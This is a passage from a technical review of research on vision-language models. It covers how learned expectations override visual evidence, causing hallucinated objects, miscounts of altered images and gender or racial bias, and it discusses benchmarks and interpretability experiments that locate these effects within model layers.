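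*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found no significant difference in any of twelve comparisons by sex, age and race, but this is weaker evidence of equitable performance than the paper suggests. Among women, reports scored 1.13 for white patients and 0.92 for others, and even this gap of nearly a fifth was not statistically significant. The score also measures overall report quality, so it could mask a difference in invented findings.

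Group differences are better established for classifiers, which output a label instead of a report. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) describes earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly labelled patients as having no findings more often if they were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid. Some of these models ranked sick patients above healthy ones about equally well across racial groups, and the difference appeared only when a single cut-off turned scores into yes or no. A captioning model that always writes the most probable word also turns graded scores into a single choice, so its errors could differ between groups in the same way. Nobody seems to have tested this on generated reports.

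The closest thing to a socially patterned hallucination comes from an experiment without images. In hospital software, an image can fail to reach the model while the text about the patient still arrives, and models often describe the missing scan anyway. *Hearsay* (2026) found that the diagnoses they invent vary with the demographic details in the text, in directions consistent with known disparities in medical AI. These diagnoses are entirely hallucinated and depend on the model's prior, since there is no image to weigh against it. Because the demographic details were given in text, the experiment tests what the model associates with a written description of a patient, not how it responds to a person's appearance.

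## Tests that set the image against the expectation

Audits count errors in ordinary photographs, where the expected answer is usually right. A caption that correctly mentions a fork scores the same whether the model detected the fork or assumed it from the knife. To distinguish these cases, researchers make the expected answer wrong. They might show a model a dog with five legs, or train it mostly on men with skateboards and test it on women with skateboards. Researchers use this design to study hallucination, social bias and language priors. Some tests change how often each answer occurs, while others change the picture.

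### Changing how often each answer occurs

Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP in 2018 by rearranging an existing set of questions about photographs so that the common answers differ between training and test. For example, most bananas might be yellow in the training pictures but green in the test pictures. A model that learned to answer "yellow" without checking the image would then do badly.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2021) did the same with gender in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*. They ranked MSCOCO's 80 kinds of object by how unevenly each appears with men and women. Starting with the most uneven, they moved pictures into the test set until it contained many combinations that are rare in training, such as women with skateboards. The result, COCO-GB V2, has the same design as VQA-CP, except that the objects create the expectation instead of the question, and the frequency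 of each gender changes instead of the frequency of the answers.

The earlier hypothetical, in which 90% of the skateboarders in training are men and a visible cue is right 75% of the time, illustrates what such a test measures. The table gives the number of correct answers on 1,000 test pictures.

| | 90% men, as in training | Half men | 90% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue | 750 | 750 | 750 |
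| Combines cue and training prior | 900 | 500 | 100 |
| Always bets against the training prior | 100 | 500 | 900 |

The numbers would be the same if the example used bananas and their colours instead of riders and their genders. The last row shows that a model can score well on reversed tests without using the image, by guessing that the usual pattern is reversed. This matters for methods that researchers tuned on VQA-CP.

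VQA-CP and COCO-GB differ in where the expectation comes from. In VQA-CP, the word "banana" in a question suggests yellow even without a picture. In COCO-GB, the model writes a caption, and the cue, such as a skateboard that suggests a man, appears only in the picture. Correcting what the model expects from text could therefore help with VQA-CP but do little for COCO-GB.

Tang and colleagues also made a milder test, COCO-GB V1, which corresponds to the middle column. It has 500 pictures of men and 500 of women, chosen so that each kind of object appears about equally often with men and women. The captioning models they tested had an average gender error rate of 7.7% on the ordinary test pictures and 12.1% on the balanced ones. For some models the change was much larger. AdapAtt had the second-lowest error rate of the eleven models on the ordinary pictures (5.5%) and the second-highest on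 the balanced ones (15.3%). On the balanced pictures, it described 27% of the women as men but only 4% of the men as women.

More than half of AdapAtt's increase comes from the larger number of women. At MSCOCO's usual ratio of three men to each woman, the same two error rates would average about 9.6%, so balancing the objects can explain only the rise from 5.5% to 9.6%.

In one of these results, training TopDown for similarity to human captions, which had increased hallucination in Rohrbach and colleagues' audit, also raised the share of women it called men from 9.0% to 15.1%. In another model, LRCN, such training lowered the error rate for women from 16.8% to 11.3% but raised the rate for men from 11.2% to 15.5%.

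### Changing the picture

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things and asked models to count. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal and to change the logos on cars and shoes. They wrote programs to draw altered versions of the other subjects, such as flags and game boards. People then rejected poor or debatable images, which left 464 pictures, each in three sizes. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Many earlier tests had put a false idea into the question, so it was unclear whether the picture or the wording misled the model.

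Five models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered originals correctly. On the test images, they averaged only 17%:

| Subject | Alteration | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 |
| Game boards | A row or column added or removed | 2.3 |
| Logos | Stripes, circles or other elements changed | 6.1 |
| Flags | A star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 |
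| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4 |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3 |
| Optical illusions | Half unaltered, half with the answer reversed | 50.9 |

The 17% average overstates the models' accuracy because it includes the illusion questions, which have two possible answers. The models scored 50.9% on those, about what guessing would give. Without them, the average is 11.4%. About three quarters of all answers were the expected ones, such as four legs for a five-legged puma. Asking directly "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" helped little, and across all subjects the models answered this type of question correctly for 25% of the altered images.

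Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so the models could not have learned about them in training. The number of dots or tally marks per cell rises towards the centre of the grid, except in one cell that breaks the pattern. In 43% of their answers about that cell, the models gave the number that would have fitted the pattern. Here the expectation came from the rest of the picture, so the language prior can't explain all of these failures.

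*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled version with 554 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair differ in the number of one clearly visible part, and most of the numbers are small. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of their errors on the altered pictures gave the usual number. If the models were simply bad at counting, their wrong answers should have been more scattered. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, but each answer was a majority vote among 25 people, which hides individual mistakes.

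Removing a part misled the models more than adding one. They gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time after a removal and 22% to 36% after an addition. A model that counts four legs on a three-legged dog has made a small object hallucination, while one that counts one tail on a three-tailed cat has left out two tails. CHAIR would miss both errors because its 80 object categories don't include legs or tails.

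The errors after removals are partly defensible, because Alzahrani and colleagues asked how many legs the animal has, not how many are visible, and a real dog with three visible legs may well have a fourth behind them. People nevertheless answered with the number shown.

Altered pictures are not always harder for a model than the originals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of the original pictures and 15.1% of the altered ones. But on the industrial pictures, it scored 72.6% on the originals and 85.1% on the altered ones. The effect depends on what the edit changes and how strongly the model expects something else.

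### What triggers the expectation

Vo and colleagues suspected that the surroundings prompted the expected answer, so they removed the backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, while the share of expected answers fell from 76% to 35%, so roughly half of the lost expected answers became other wrong answers. Weakening the expectation did not by itself make the models count well. For flags, boards and other drawn images, the procedure also changed much of the picture, so the gain may not come only from the missing background.

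Alzahrani and colleagues found a smaller effect when they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points. Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word such as "animal" made almost no difference, so the models must have recognized the animal from the picture. However, accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points when Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo.

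Another experiment seems to contradict the background result. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used images such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. They gave the model a statement to complete and compared its scores for the answer the image supports and the expected answer. Cropping the image to the unexpected object lowered the share of image-supported answers for eight of nine models, by 2 to 13 points.

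The difference may come from the text. After the crop removes the pirate from the image, the statement about the eagle still mentions him, which can bias the model toward a parrot. The neutral question in the leg-counting test gives no such hint. Removing visual context can weaken an expectation that comes from the image, but not one that comes from the text.

Vankadaru and DuTell also tested how the strength of the expectation and the clarity of the image combine. Taking logarithms of the Bayes formula from earlier gives

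$$\log\frac{p(\text{eagle}\mid v,x)}{p(\text{parrot}\mid v,x)} = \log\frac{p(\text{eagle}\mid x)}{p(\text{parrot}\mid x)} + \log\frac{p(v\mid \text{eagle},x)}{p(v\mid \text{parrot},x)}$$

The first term on the right is the prior and the second is the evidence from the image. If models work roughly like this, a clearer image and a weaker prior should each help, and the two effects should add up. To test this, Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the images or added noise in steps, and measured the prior by running each model without an image.

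Both effects appeared in ten of eleven open models, and the size of one seldom depended on the other. Together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in outcomes, which is too little to predict how a model will treat a particular picture. In the three LLaVA models, changing the strength of the prior by adding a phrase before the statement also moved the answers in the predicted direction. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* similarly changed answers by rewording captions while keeping the picture the same.

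The visual evidence against the expected answer is concentrated in a small part of the image. Vankadaru and DuTell blurred whole images, then restored only the unexpected object, typically 10% to 11% of the pixels. The share of image-supported answers rose by 10 to 35 points, depending on the model. Restoring an equal area elsewhere changed that share by −2 to +6 points. This is good evidence that the models use the object itself, not just a general impression that the picture is strange.

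### Misperception or expectation

A model that reports four legs on a five-legged dog may have missed the fifth leg, or it may have detected the leg and still given the usual answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried to separate these explanations by adding a few correctly answered questions about other animals to the prompt. These examples should not enable a model to count legs if it lacks that ability, but they may lead it to use the image if an expectation is overriding its count.

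The tests covered counting, colour, shape, direction and spatial relations. The examples covered the possible answers evenly and mixed ordinary with altered pictures where possible, so that a model could not gain just by learning which answer was most common. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. A smaller version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures but lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The models therefore already had much of the necessary visual ability.

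The counting results are less clear. The largest model gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. Some of the gain may come from giving unusual numbers more readily rather than from using the image better. Vo and colleagues had also tried examples, such as pumas with five legs, and found they did not help. Some of the models' responses questioned whether the examples were valid. The later experiment used different models and balanced its examples more carefully, and either change could explain the better result.

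In a broader test of easy questions, most errors seem to come from misperception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, 316 of them with an image. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were errors about position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Models answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise in only 8% of wrong answers.

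Expectations may cause more than the 8% of visual errors attributed to them. Kelly and colleagues had another model, Claude Fable 5.2, classify each error from the question, the correct answer, one failed response and any image. It is hard to tell from the response alone why a count is wrong. If a model counts four legs on a five-legged dog, the error looks like a miscount even when an expectation caused it. Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element, and an altered animal usually differs from the normal one by one leg. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases, but two models can agree and both be wrong about the cause.

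Most of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* do not set an image against a strong expectation. One asks how many mugs have no steam rising from them. A model has little reason to expect a particular number, so failures on such questions are better evidence of weak perception.

More reasoning helps less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its reliability score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. To score on a question, the model must answer four versions of it correctly on four attempts each. The effect was also small in *CounterCount*, where turning on reasoning raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points across four models.

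### Newer models and the problem of frequency

Newer models do better on the images that Vo and colleagues made. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the counting and yes-or-no questions combined. The five models of 2025 scored 17% on the counting questions and 25% on the yes-or-no questions, so their comparable combined score must lie between those two figures. Gemini 3.5 Flash is well above that range but still gets about two in five questions wrong.

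The strongest models of late 2026 have no published scores on these images yet, but Vankadaru and DuTell tested three recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on their pirate-and-eagle type of image. When they cropped the picture to the unexpected object, the models' answers matched the image 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 30% to 51% for a random crop of the same size. These models usually accept an unexpected object when it fills the picture, which is an easier task than noticing one extra leg.

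On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models sometimes failed, and most of the 18 models tested came out after the team finished collecting them. The high score therefore suggests real progress on this kind of question, but it does not show how GPT-6.2 Astra would do with altered animals.

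Lan and colleagues show how much such scores depend on the selection of images. They generated pictures with unexpected objects, materials or numbers of parts, along with questions that cannot be answered from the image, and kept only the items that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong. Six models then averaged between 17.8% and 31.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 22.3% is low partly because the items were selected from its errors. The other five models were not used in the selection, but models often fail on the same pictures, so their scores are probably also lower than they would be on an unfiltered set. The results are evidence that difficult cases still exist, but they don't establish that recent models fail on most unexpected images.

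None of these tests measures how often an image conflicts with the model's expectation in everyday use, and the overall error rate depends on that frequency. In *CounterCount*, the models were wrong on average on 8.4% of ordinary pictures and 50.5% of altered ones. If one picture in a hundred were unusual in this way, the overall error rate would be 8.8%. If one in ten were, it would be 12.6%. In both cases the models would still fail on about half of the unusual pictures, so if those pictures mostly showed one group of people, the overall error rate would hide a large social bias.

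### Swapping the person in the picture

Tests for social bias often use a counterfactual image, which changes one characteristic of a person and keeps the rest of the picture the same. GenderBias-VL, which Xiao and colleagues released in 2024, contains 34,581 pairs of visual questions covering 177 occupations. They generated pictures of people at work and a second version of each with the person's gender changed. The model has to choose between two similar occupations, one done mostly by men and the other mostly by women. If its choice changes with the person's gender, it is using gender to infer the occupation.

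SocialCounterfactuals (Howard et al., 2024) contains 171,000 image-caption pairs showing people in the same occupation or role who differ in combinations of race, gender and physical characteristics. The combinations let researchers measure results for subgroups such as Black women, which separate averages for race and gender could hide. In less direct tests, a model describes a person or fills in a form about them, and researchers compare the words or details it adds for different groups.

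These tests examine gender-to-context bias, whereas COCO-GB examines context-to-gender bias. They also require the opposite behaviour to the tests with altered animals. A model should change its answer when an animal gains an extra leg, but not when a nurse's gender changes, because the occupation is still the same. A model that ignored the image would fail every question about extra legs but give consistent answers about the nurse, even if it wrongly said "doctor" both times. A good result on one test is therefore little evidence of how a model will do on the other. Making a model more sensitive to the whole image could improve its leg counts while making its guesses about occupations depend more on gender.

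A counterfactual image can show that a characteristic causes a change in the answer, but only if nothing else in the picture has changed. Image generators make this difficult because they also tend to draw what is typical. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. Similarly, a generator that changes a man into a woman might also change the clothes, the age or the tools in the picture. The answer could then change because of those details rather than gender.

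A small test by Lan and colleagues gives some evidence that the counting errors are not caused by images looking artificial. They edited 20 real photographs to change the number of parts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash counted correctly in 30% of them, compared with 26% of the generated images. This comparison does not show whether editing a person's gender changes other details.

These experiments also leave open whether the same models fail on both objects and people. Vo and colleagues and Alzahrani and colleagues did not measure social bias, and GenderBias-VL and SocialCounterfactuals did not test whether models count extra legs correctly. To find out, researchers would have to run both kinds of test on the same models and check whether those that do worse on one also do worse on the other.

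### Stereotypes and hallucination in text

The most direct test of whether stereotypes cause hallucinations uses only text. In *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models short written scenes and asked which of four people had done something. Each scene contained the answer, so choosing the wrong person meant contradicting the text, which counts as a hallucination under the definition used for text.

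In one scene, two neighbours receive bad news. One has post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and the other has wavy hair. The neighbour with PTSD has to calm the other, who is about to break a coffee table. The model must say who reacted violently. The text points to the neighbour with wavy hair, but a model that associates PTSD with violence may choose the neighbour with PTSD. The stereotyped version swaps the two characteristics and leaves the rest of the story unchanged.

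For each pair of versions, Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the model hallucinated in one and not the other. If $b$ is the number of pairs with an error only in the counter-stereotyped version, and $c$ the number with an error only in the stereotyped one, their test statistic is

$$X = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Pairs in which the model is right both times or wrong both times do not count, since the stereotype made no difference there.

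The tests covered seven models and five kinds of social bias (age, disability, gender, religion and socioeconomic status), for a total of 35 comparisons. Moving from the stereotyped to the counter-stereotyped scene significantly increased hallucination in 32 of them. The exceptions were GPT-4o-mini on age and gender and Mistral on religion. Because only the characteristics changed between the two scenes, this is evidence of a causal effect.

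A statistically significant effect can still be small. In a hypothetical set of 1,500 pairs, a model might err only on the counter-stereotyped version in 64 pairs and only on the stereotyped version in 36. This gives an $X$ of 7.8, well above the threshold, although the hallucination rates differ by less than two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also produced many scenes from the same templates, so the pairs are not fully independent and the test probably overstates the certainty of some results.

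The kind of error supports their explanation better than the number of significant results does. Each scene also includes people without a relevant social characteristic, such as a friend who owns a guitar. In counter-stereotyped scenes, the only significant increase was in choices of the person with the contrasting characteristic, as when a model blames the neighbour with PTSD. If these scenes were simply harder to understand, models should have chosen the people without a relevant characteristic more often too. The models were also more confident in these errors than in other hallucinations, and almost as confident as in their correct answers, which makes the errors harder to detect.

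The wrong answer in this experiment combines all three faults, as did the caption that turned a girl on a skateboard into a boy. It is a hallucination and an effect of social bias, and it is also a failure of robustness because the model makes the error when the text contradicts its expectation. The experiment shows that a language model can produce this combination without misreading an image, but not how often this happens with photographs, where the model has to infer social characteristics from a person's appearance and may also misread the scene.

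## Where in the model expectation overrides the image

If object errors and social errors are one problem, they should arise in the same part of the model. Some researchers have looked for that part by asking the model simpler questions to find the step where it goes wrong. Others have measured or altered its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

### Breaking one answer into four stages

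*When Words Speak Louder than Images* tests models on photographs with a word missing from the caption. One photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." A model that follows its expectation fills the gap with "volleyball". The researchers divided the task into four stages and wrote questions for the first three:

| Stage | What the model has to answer | Right answer |
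|---|---|---|
| Seeing the object | Is soccer being played in the image? | Yes |
| Relating it | Are the women playing soccer? Are the men playing volleyball? | Yes, yes |
| Rejecting the misleading cue | Are the women playing volleyball? Are the men playing soccer? | No, no |
| Deciding | The original caption with the gap | Soccer |

They then took captions that a model completed wrongly without the image. They counted a case as biased if the model kept its wrong word after receiving the image, and as unbiased if it corrected the word. Across four models, average accuracy was lower in biased cases than in unbiased ones, by 9.8 points for seeing the object, 10.7 for relating it and 33.7 for rejecting the misleading cue.

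The 33.7-point gap probably overstates the importance of the third stage. A model that completes the caption with "volleyball" is likely to say yes when asked whether the women are playing volleyball, because that is the same mistake in another form. The first two stages also have little room for a gap, because their right answers are always "yes" and a tendency to say yes raises the scores. Gemma 3 4B, for instance, was right about the object in 92.9% of biased cases.

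The researchers also measured two factors that might explain the final answers. The first is the strength of the language prior. If $\hat{w}$ is the word the model chooses from the caption alone and $w^*$ is the correct word, then

$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w} \mid \text{caption})}{P(\hat{w} \mid \text{caption}) + P(w^* \mid \text{caption})}$$

If the model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.6 and "soccer" 0.15, the score is 0.8. The other factor, cross-modal coverage, is the share of the relevant visual details that the caption already mentions:

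$$p_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{relevant details mentioned in the caption}}{\text{all relevant details in the image}}$$

For one picture, annotators listed a woman, a baby, the woman holding the baby, a white signed surface and a marker. The caption mentioned four of these five details, so its coverage was 0.8.

A logistic regression on 2,839 captions related both factors to whether the model chose a correct word. A positive coefficient means correct answers become more likely as the factor rises.

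| Model | Coverage | Language prior |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.409 | −1.740 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.209 | −1.910 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.080 (not significant) | −1.609 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 1.165 | −3.012 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 1.082 | −3.713 |

The prior score runs from about 0.5 to 1, since $\hat{w}$ is the model's first choice. Over that range, the coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer fall by 55% to 84%. Some of this drop may have little to do with the strength of the prior, because the score is exactly 0.5 whenever the model's first choice is the correct word, and those captions are easier.

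When models had passed all three question stages, a prior score of at least 0.99 lowered their accuracy by only 1.8 to 7.8 points, and they still completed about 90% to 96% of these captions correctly. Wording alone can cause this kind of error. Qwen2.5-VL completed "A man holding a __ at the dinner table" with "corn". When the researchers moved "at the dinner table" to the front, the model correctly wrote "baby".

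The four stages describe the task, and the researchers do not claim that a model works through them in order. Their method relies on the model's answers, so it cannot locate the error inside the network.

### Object errors in the network's layers

Applying a model's final output step to the activations at an intermediate layer gives the word the model would choose if it stopped there. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, did this for ten models and 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. On average, the colour in the picture ("blue") overtook the usual colour ("yellow") between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model.

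The models that answered "yellow" had usually encoded the blue. A simple classifier could read the colour from activations a tenth of the way through the model, with almost the same accuracy whether the final answer was right or wrong. The failure therefore seems to come later, when the model weighs the colour in the image against the colour it expects.

To test what causes the answer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activations from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Replacing the activations of the whole sequence at one layer changed the answer from the visible colour to the expected one in 60% to 84% of cases. Almost all of this effect came from the image tokens. Replacing only those of the last token, where the model produces its answer, changed at most 1% of answers. This is good evidence that the image tokens still carry the colour at that depth, but weaker evidence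 about where the expectation enters, because inserting activations for a yellow banana is much like showing the model one.

Other work also suggests that some object errors arise after the image encoder. *NoLan* (2026) reports that LLaVA's encoder, used alone, could accurately detect whether an object was present in cases where the full model hallucinated. This test used only POPE's random objects, its easiest set. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that models often pay as much attention to the image when they name an absent object as when they name one that is present, so inattention cannot explain all hallucinations. It attributes some hallucinations to unclear visual evidence and others to expectations from context.

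*FADE* (2026) locates the override more specifically. Each layer contains an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward component, which processes each token separately. In ten wrong answers, attention still pushed towards the right answer on average, while the feed-forward components in layers 16 to 22 pushed against it. In 40 correct answers, both components pushed towards the right answer. Ten errors are too few to establish a general rule.

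The largest of these tests of object hallucination found a different pattern. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, gave five models 1,000 of POPE's adversarial questions. They added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored the original activations one component at a time. If $\Delta$ is the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, a component's effect is

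$$\text{effect} = \Delta_{\text{restored}} - \Delta_{\text{noisy}}$$

Components that mattered more for correct answers were mostly in the middle and late layers, while those that mattered more for hallucinations were mostly in the early layers and at both ends of the network. This does not fit a simple account in which early layers register the image and late layers override it.

Liu and colleagues also found that the components behind correct answers pushed towards the wrong answer when the model hallucinated. This is not very surprising, because the original run had already produced the wrong answer in those cases, and any component that passed on that answer would also push towards it.

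Weakening the hallucination components reduced object hallucination by up to 76% while lowering accuracy by no more than two points, which is firmer evidence that these components matter. It also reduced errors about relations between objects, but not errors about attributes such as colour. Reporting an absent fork and wrongly calling a banana yellow may therefore have different mechanisms, even though neither error involves a social group.

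Expectations that come from the prompt may have yet another mechanism. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked three models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three. Disabling a small set of attention heads, the units that make up an attention component, cut the resulting errors by at least 40%. The models differed in how these heads copied the number from the prompt.

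### Female associations that fade before the answer

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, looked for a similar gap between activations and answers for gender. They generated over 800 pictures of people in 15 occupations, with faces hidden or missing so that gender was not visible. They first asked four models to describe what the person was doing, and three almost always used gender-neutral language. When they made the models guess the person's gender, the models called 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of US hairdressers are women.

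To see what the image tokens contained, the researchers compared each token at each layer with lists of male and female words. For the $k = 20$ nearest words, the score is

$$\text{LALS} = \frac{\text{female words} - \text{male words}}{k}$$

A token with 14 female and 6 male neighbours would score 0.4. A picture's score is the average over the 5% of its tokens with the strongest associations.

For firefighters and construction workers, the activations leaned male throughout and the answers were male. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the activations leaned female in the middle of the network, but that association fell sharply before the end, and most answers across the models were male. For nurses and makeup artists, the female association also weakened, but enough remained for most answers to be female. The researchers never found the reverse, a male association in the middle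 followed by a female answer.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues then altered the activations of one model, Qwen2-VL, to test whether the middle-layer association affected the answer. At layer 16 of 28, they removed the direction in activation space that separates female from male words:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

Here $h$ is an image token's activation and $d$ is the gender direction, scaled to length one. "Female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, and stayed at 0% for firefighters. Each occupation had 20 pictures, so "female" answers for nurses fell from 13 pictures to 6.

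Adding a female direction had the opposite effect. For three occupations that the model usually called male, it raised "female" answers from about 22% to 100%. A random direction of the same size changed almost nothing. Together, these tests are good evidence that the middle-layer association influences the answer, but they do not show what weakens it later. A general drift towards male words in the last layers would produce the same curves as a process that specifically weakens female associations.

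This failure also differs in kind from the blue banana, where answering "yellow" contradicts a visible color. The gender test has no visible evidence of gender to contradict. Instead, a general expectation that people are male overrides another expectation, the stereotype that associates a florist's shop with women.

The associations respond to what is in the picture. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female association, and a pink hat roughly halved the male association for construction workers. With a picture, the female association fades in the late layers of the language model. When the researchers gave Qwen2-VL only the name of an occupation, the female association for nurses, florists and librarians grew in those layers instead. They conclude that the associations originate in the image encoder.

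*Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (2025) found a related pattern for both gender and race. Fairness peaked in the intermediate layers and fluctuated in the last ten.

### Replacing activations to trace gender bias

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, varied the prompt and kept the image the same. They asked questions such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?", once with the person's true gender and once with the opposite one. The total effect is how much this switch changes the model's tendency to say yes. To measure one layer's contribution, they ran the opposite-gender prompt again and replaced that layer's activations with a mixture:

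$$A_{\text{mixed}} = 0.4\,A_{\text{true}} + 0.6\,A_{\text{opposite}}$$

If the mixture affects the answer, the layer is sensitive to the gender word. The table shows the contributions on MSCOCO photographs as a percentage of the total effect. Each layer is tested separately, so the percentages need not add up to 100.

| Model | Last language layer | Image encoder layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28 | 23–24 |
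| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87 | 63–64 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 60 | 48 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 27 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the language layers are the most sensitive and that the balance between the language and image layers depends on the architecture. In InstructBLIP, it also depended on the prompt, and the image layers had the larger effect when the question left out the occupation.

The effects of 23% to 64% reported for the LLaVA image encoders are poor evidence that the encoders carry gender bias. A LLaVA encoder processes the picture without receiving the prompt, so its activations should be identical for "male nurse" and "female nurse". Replacing activations from one with those from the other should therefore change nothing, as happened with InstructBLIP. The effects may come from how the replacement worked in practice.

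The total effect isn't a pure measure of bias either. If the picture shows a woman, a model should answer yes less often when the question is about a man. A layer that helps the model detect this mismatch would count as sensitive even though it is working correctly.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the sensitive layers were good places to reduce bias. They weakened the feed-forward weights of six layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one layer at a time, and found only a weak correlation (0.33) between a layer's sensitivity and the change in bias. Language layer 16 had the second-highest sensitivity, yet weakening it changed the bias score by only 0.003. Weakening the image layers changed the score by at least 0.16, but perhaps only because the model could no longer process images properly.

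### Absent objects in pictures of men and women

The main evidence against blaming only the language model comes from Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*. They studied GLIP, a model that receives an image and a list of object names and marks the objects it finds. GLIP doesn't write captions, but it can still report an absent object. For each kind of object $j$, Weng and colleagues measured how often this happened in pictures of men and of women, and added up the gaps:

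$$\text{Bias} = \sum_j \left| \text{FPR}_{j,\text{man}} - \text{FPR}_{j,\text{woman}} \right|$$

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of pictures without an object in which the model reports that object. Comparing FPR between pictures of men and pictures of women is one of the few ways to break down object hallucination by gender. On MSCOCO, the gaps added up to 1.434 over 66 kinds of object, an average of about two percentage points. The same comparison between two random halves of the pictures of men gave only 0.278, so chance explains little of the gap between men and women. GLIP tended to falsely report furniture and pets in pictures of women and vehicles in pictures of men.

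Weng and colleagues then removed gender information from the image and the text separately. Covering the person in the image reduced bias by 33% on MSCOCO and 13% on the smaller PASCAL-SENTENCE dataset. Replacing "man" or "woman" with "person" in the text reduced it by 15% and 6%.

A causal mediation analysis tested which components carried the effect. It left the input unchanged but gave a component the activations it would have had with the person covered. Doing this for the image encoder's attention heads alone produced about 53% of the effect of covering the person. Doing the same for the part of the model that combines image and text reduced bias on MSCOCO by up to 18%, and the version with neutral text reduced it by up to 13%.

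The comparison between image and text is uneven because covering a person removes clothes, posture and anything in front of the body, while the text is a plain list of names with little to remove. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the simple text probably influenced the result. Two thirds of the bias on MSCOCO remained after they covered the person, and some of it may come from the surroundings. Kitchens, for example, appear with women more often than most other scenes do, so a detector that falsely reports kitchen objects in kitchens would show a gender gap without using gender.

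Weng and colleagues avoided some of these problems with a more targeted experiment. They averaged the features of each image with those of a copy in which the face was replaced with one of the opposite gender, leaving the surroundings the same. This reduced bias on MSCOCO by 22%, compared with 8% for a similar change to the text. GLIP's overall detection score barely fell, from 46.6 to 46.2. Gender cues in the image therefore influence which absent objects the model detects.

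### Why the accounts disagree

One account attributes both hallucination and social bias to the language model. *NoLan* and *FADE* attribute object hallucination to its priors. In *ViD*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) attribute gender bias to the same priors and mask attention to favour the image. Another account holds that the image encoder also carries social bias, as Weng and colleagues argue for GLIP and Marin-Llobet and colleagues for generative models.

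Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of bias. Weng and colleagues measured gender-to-context bias, in which a person's gender changes the objects that the model reports. Covering the person removes the cue for the stereotype, so it should reduce this bias even if the stereotype is stored in the language part of the model. In context-to-gender bias, the context changes the gender that the model reports, as when it calls a girl on a skateboard a boy. Here, covering the person removes the evidence against the stereotype. When Burns and colleagues covered people completely, their captioning model still used gendered words, mostly male ones. Covering people can thus reduce one kind of gender bias and worsen the other, and neither result shows where the model stores the association.

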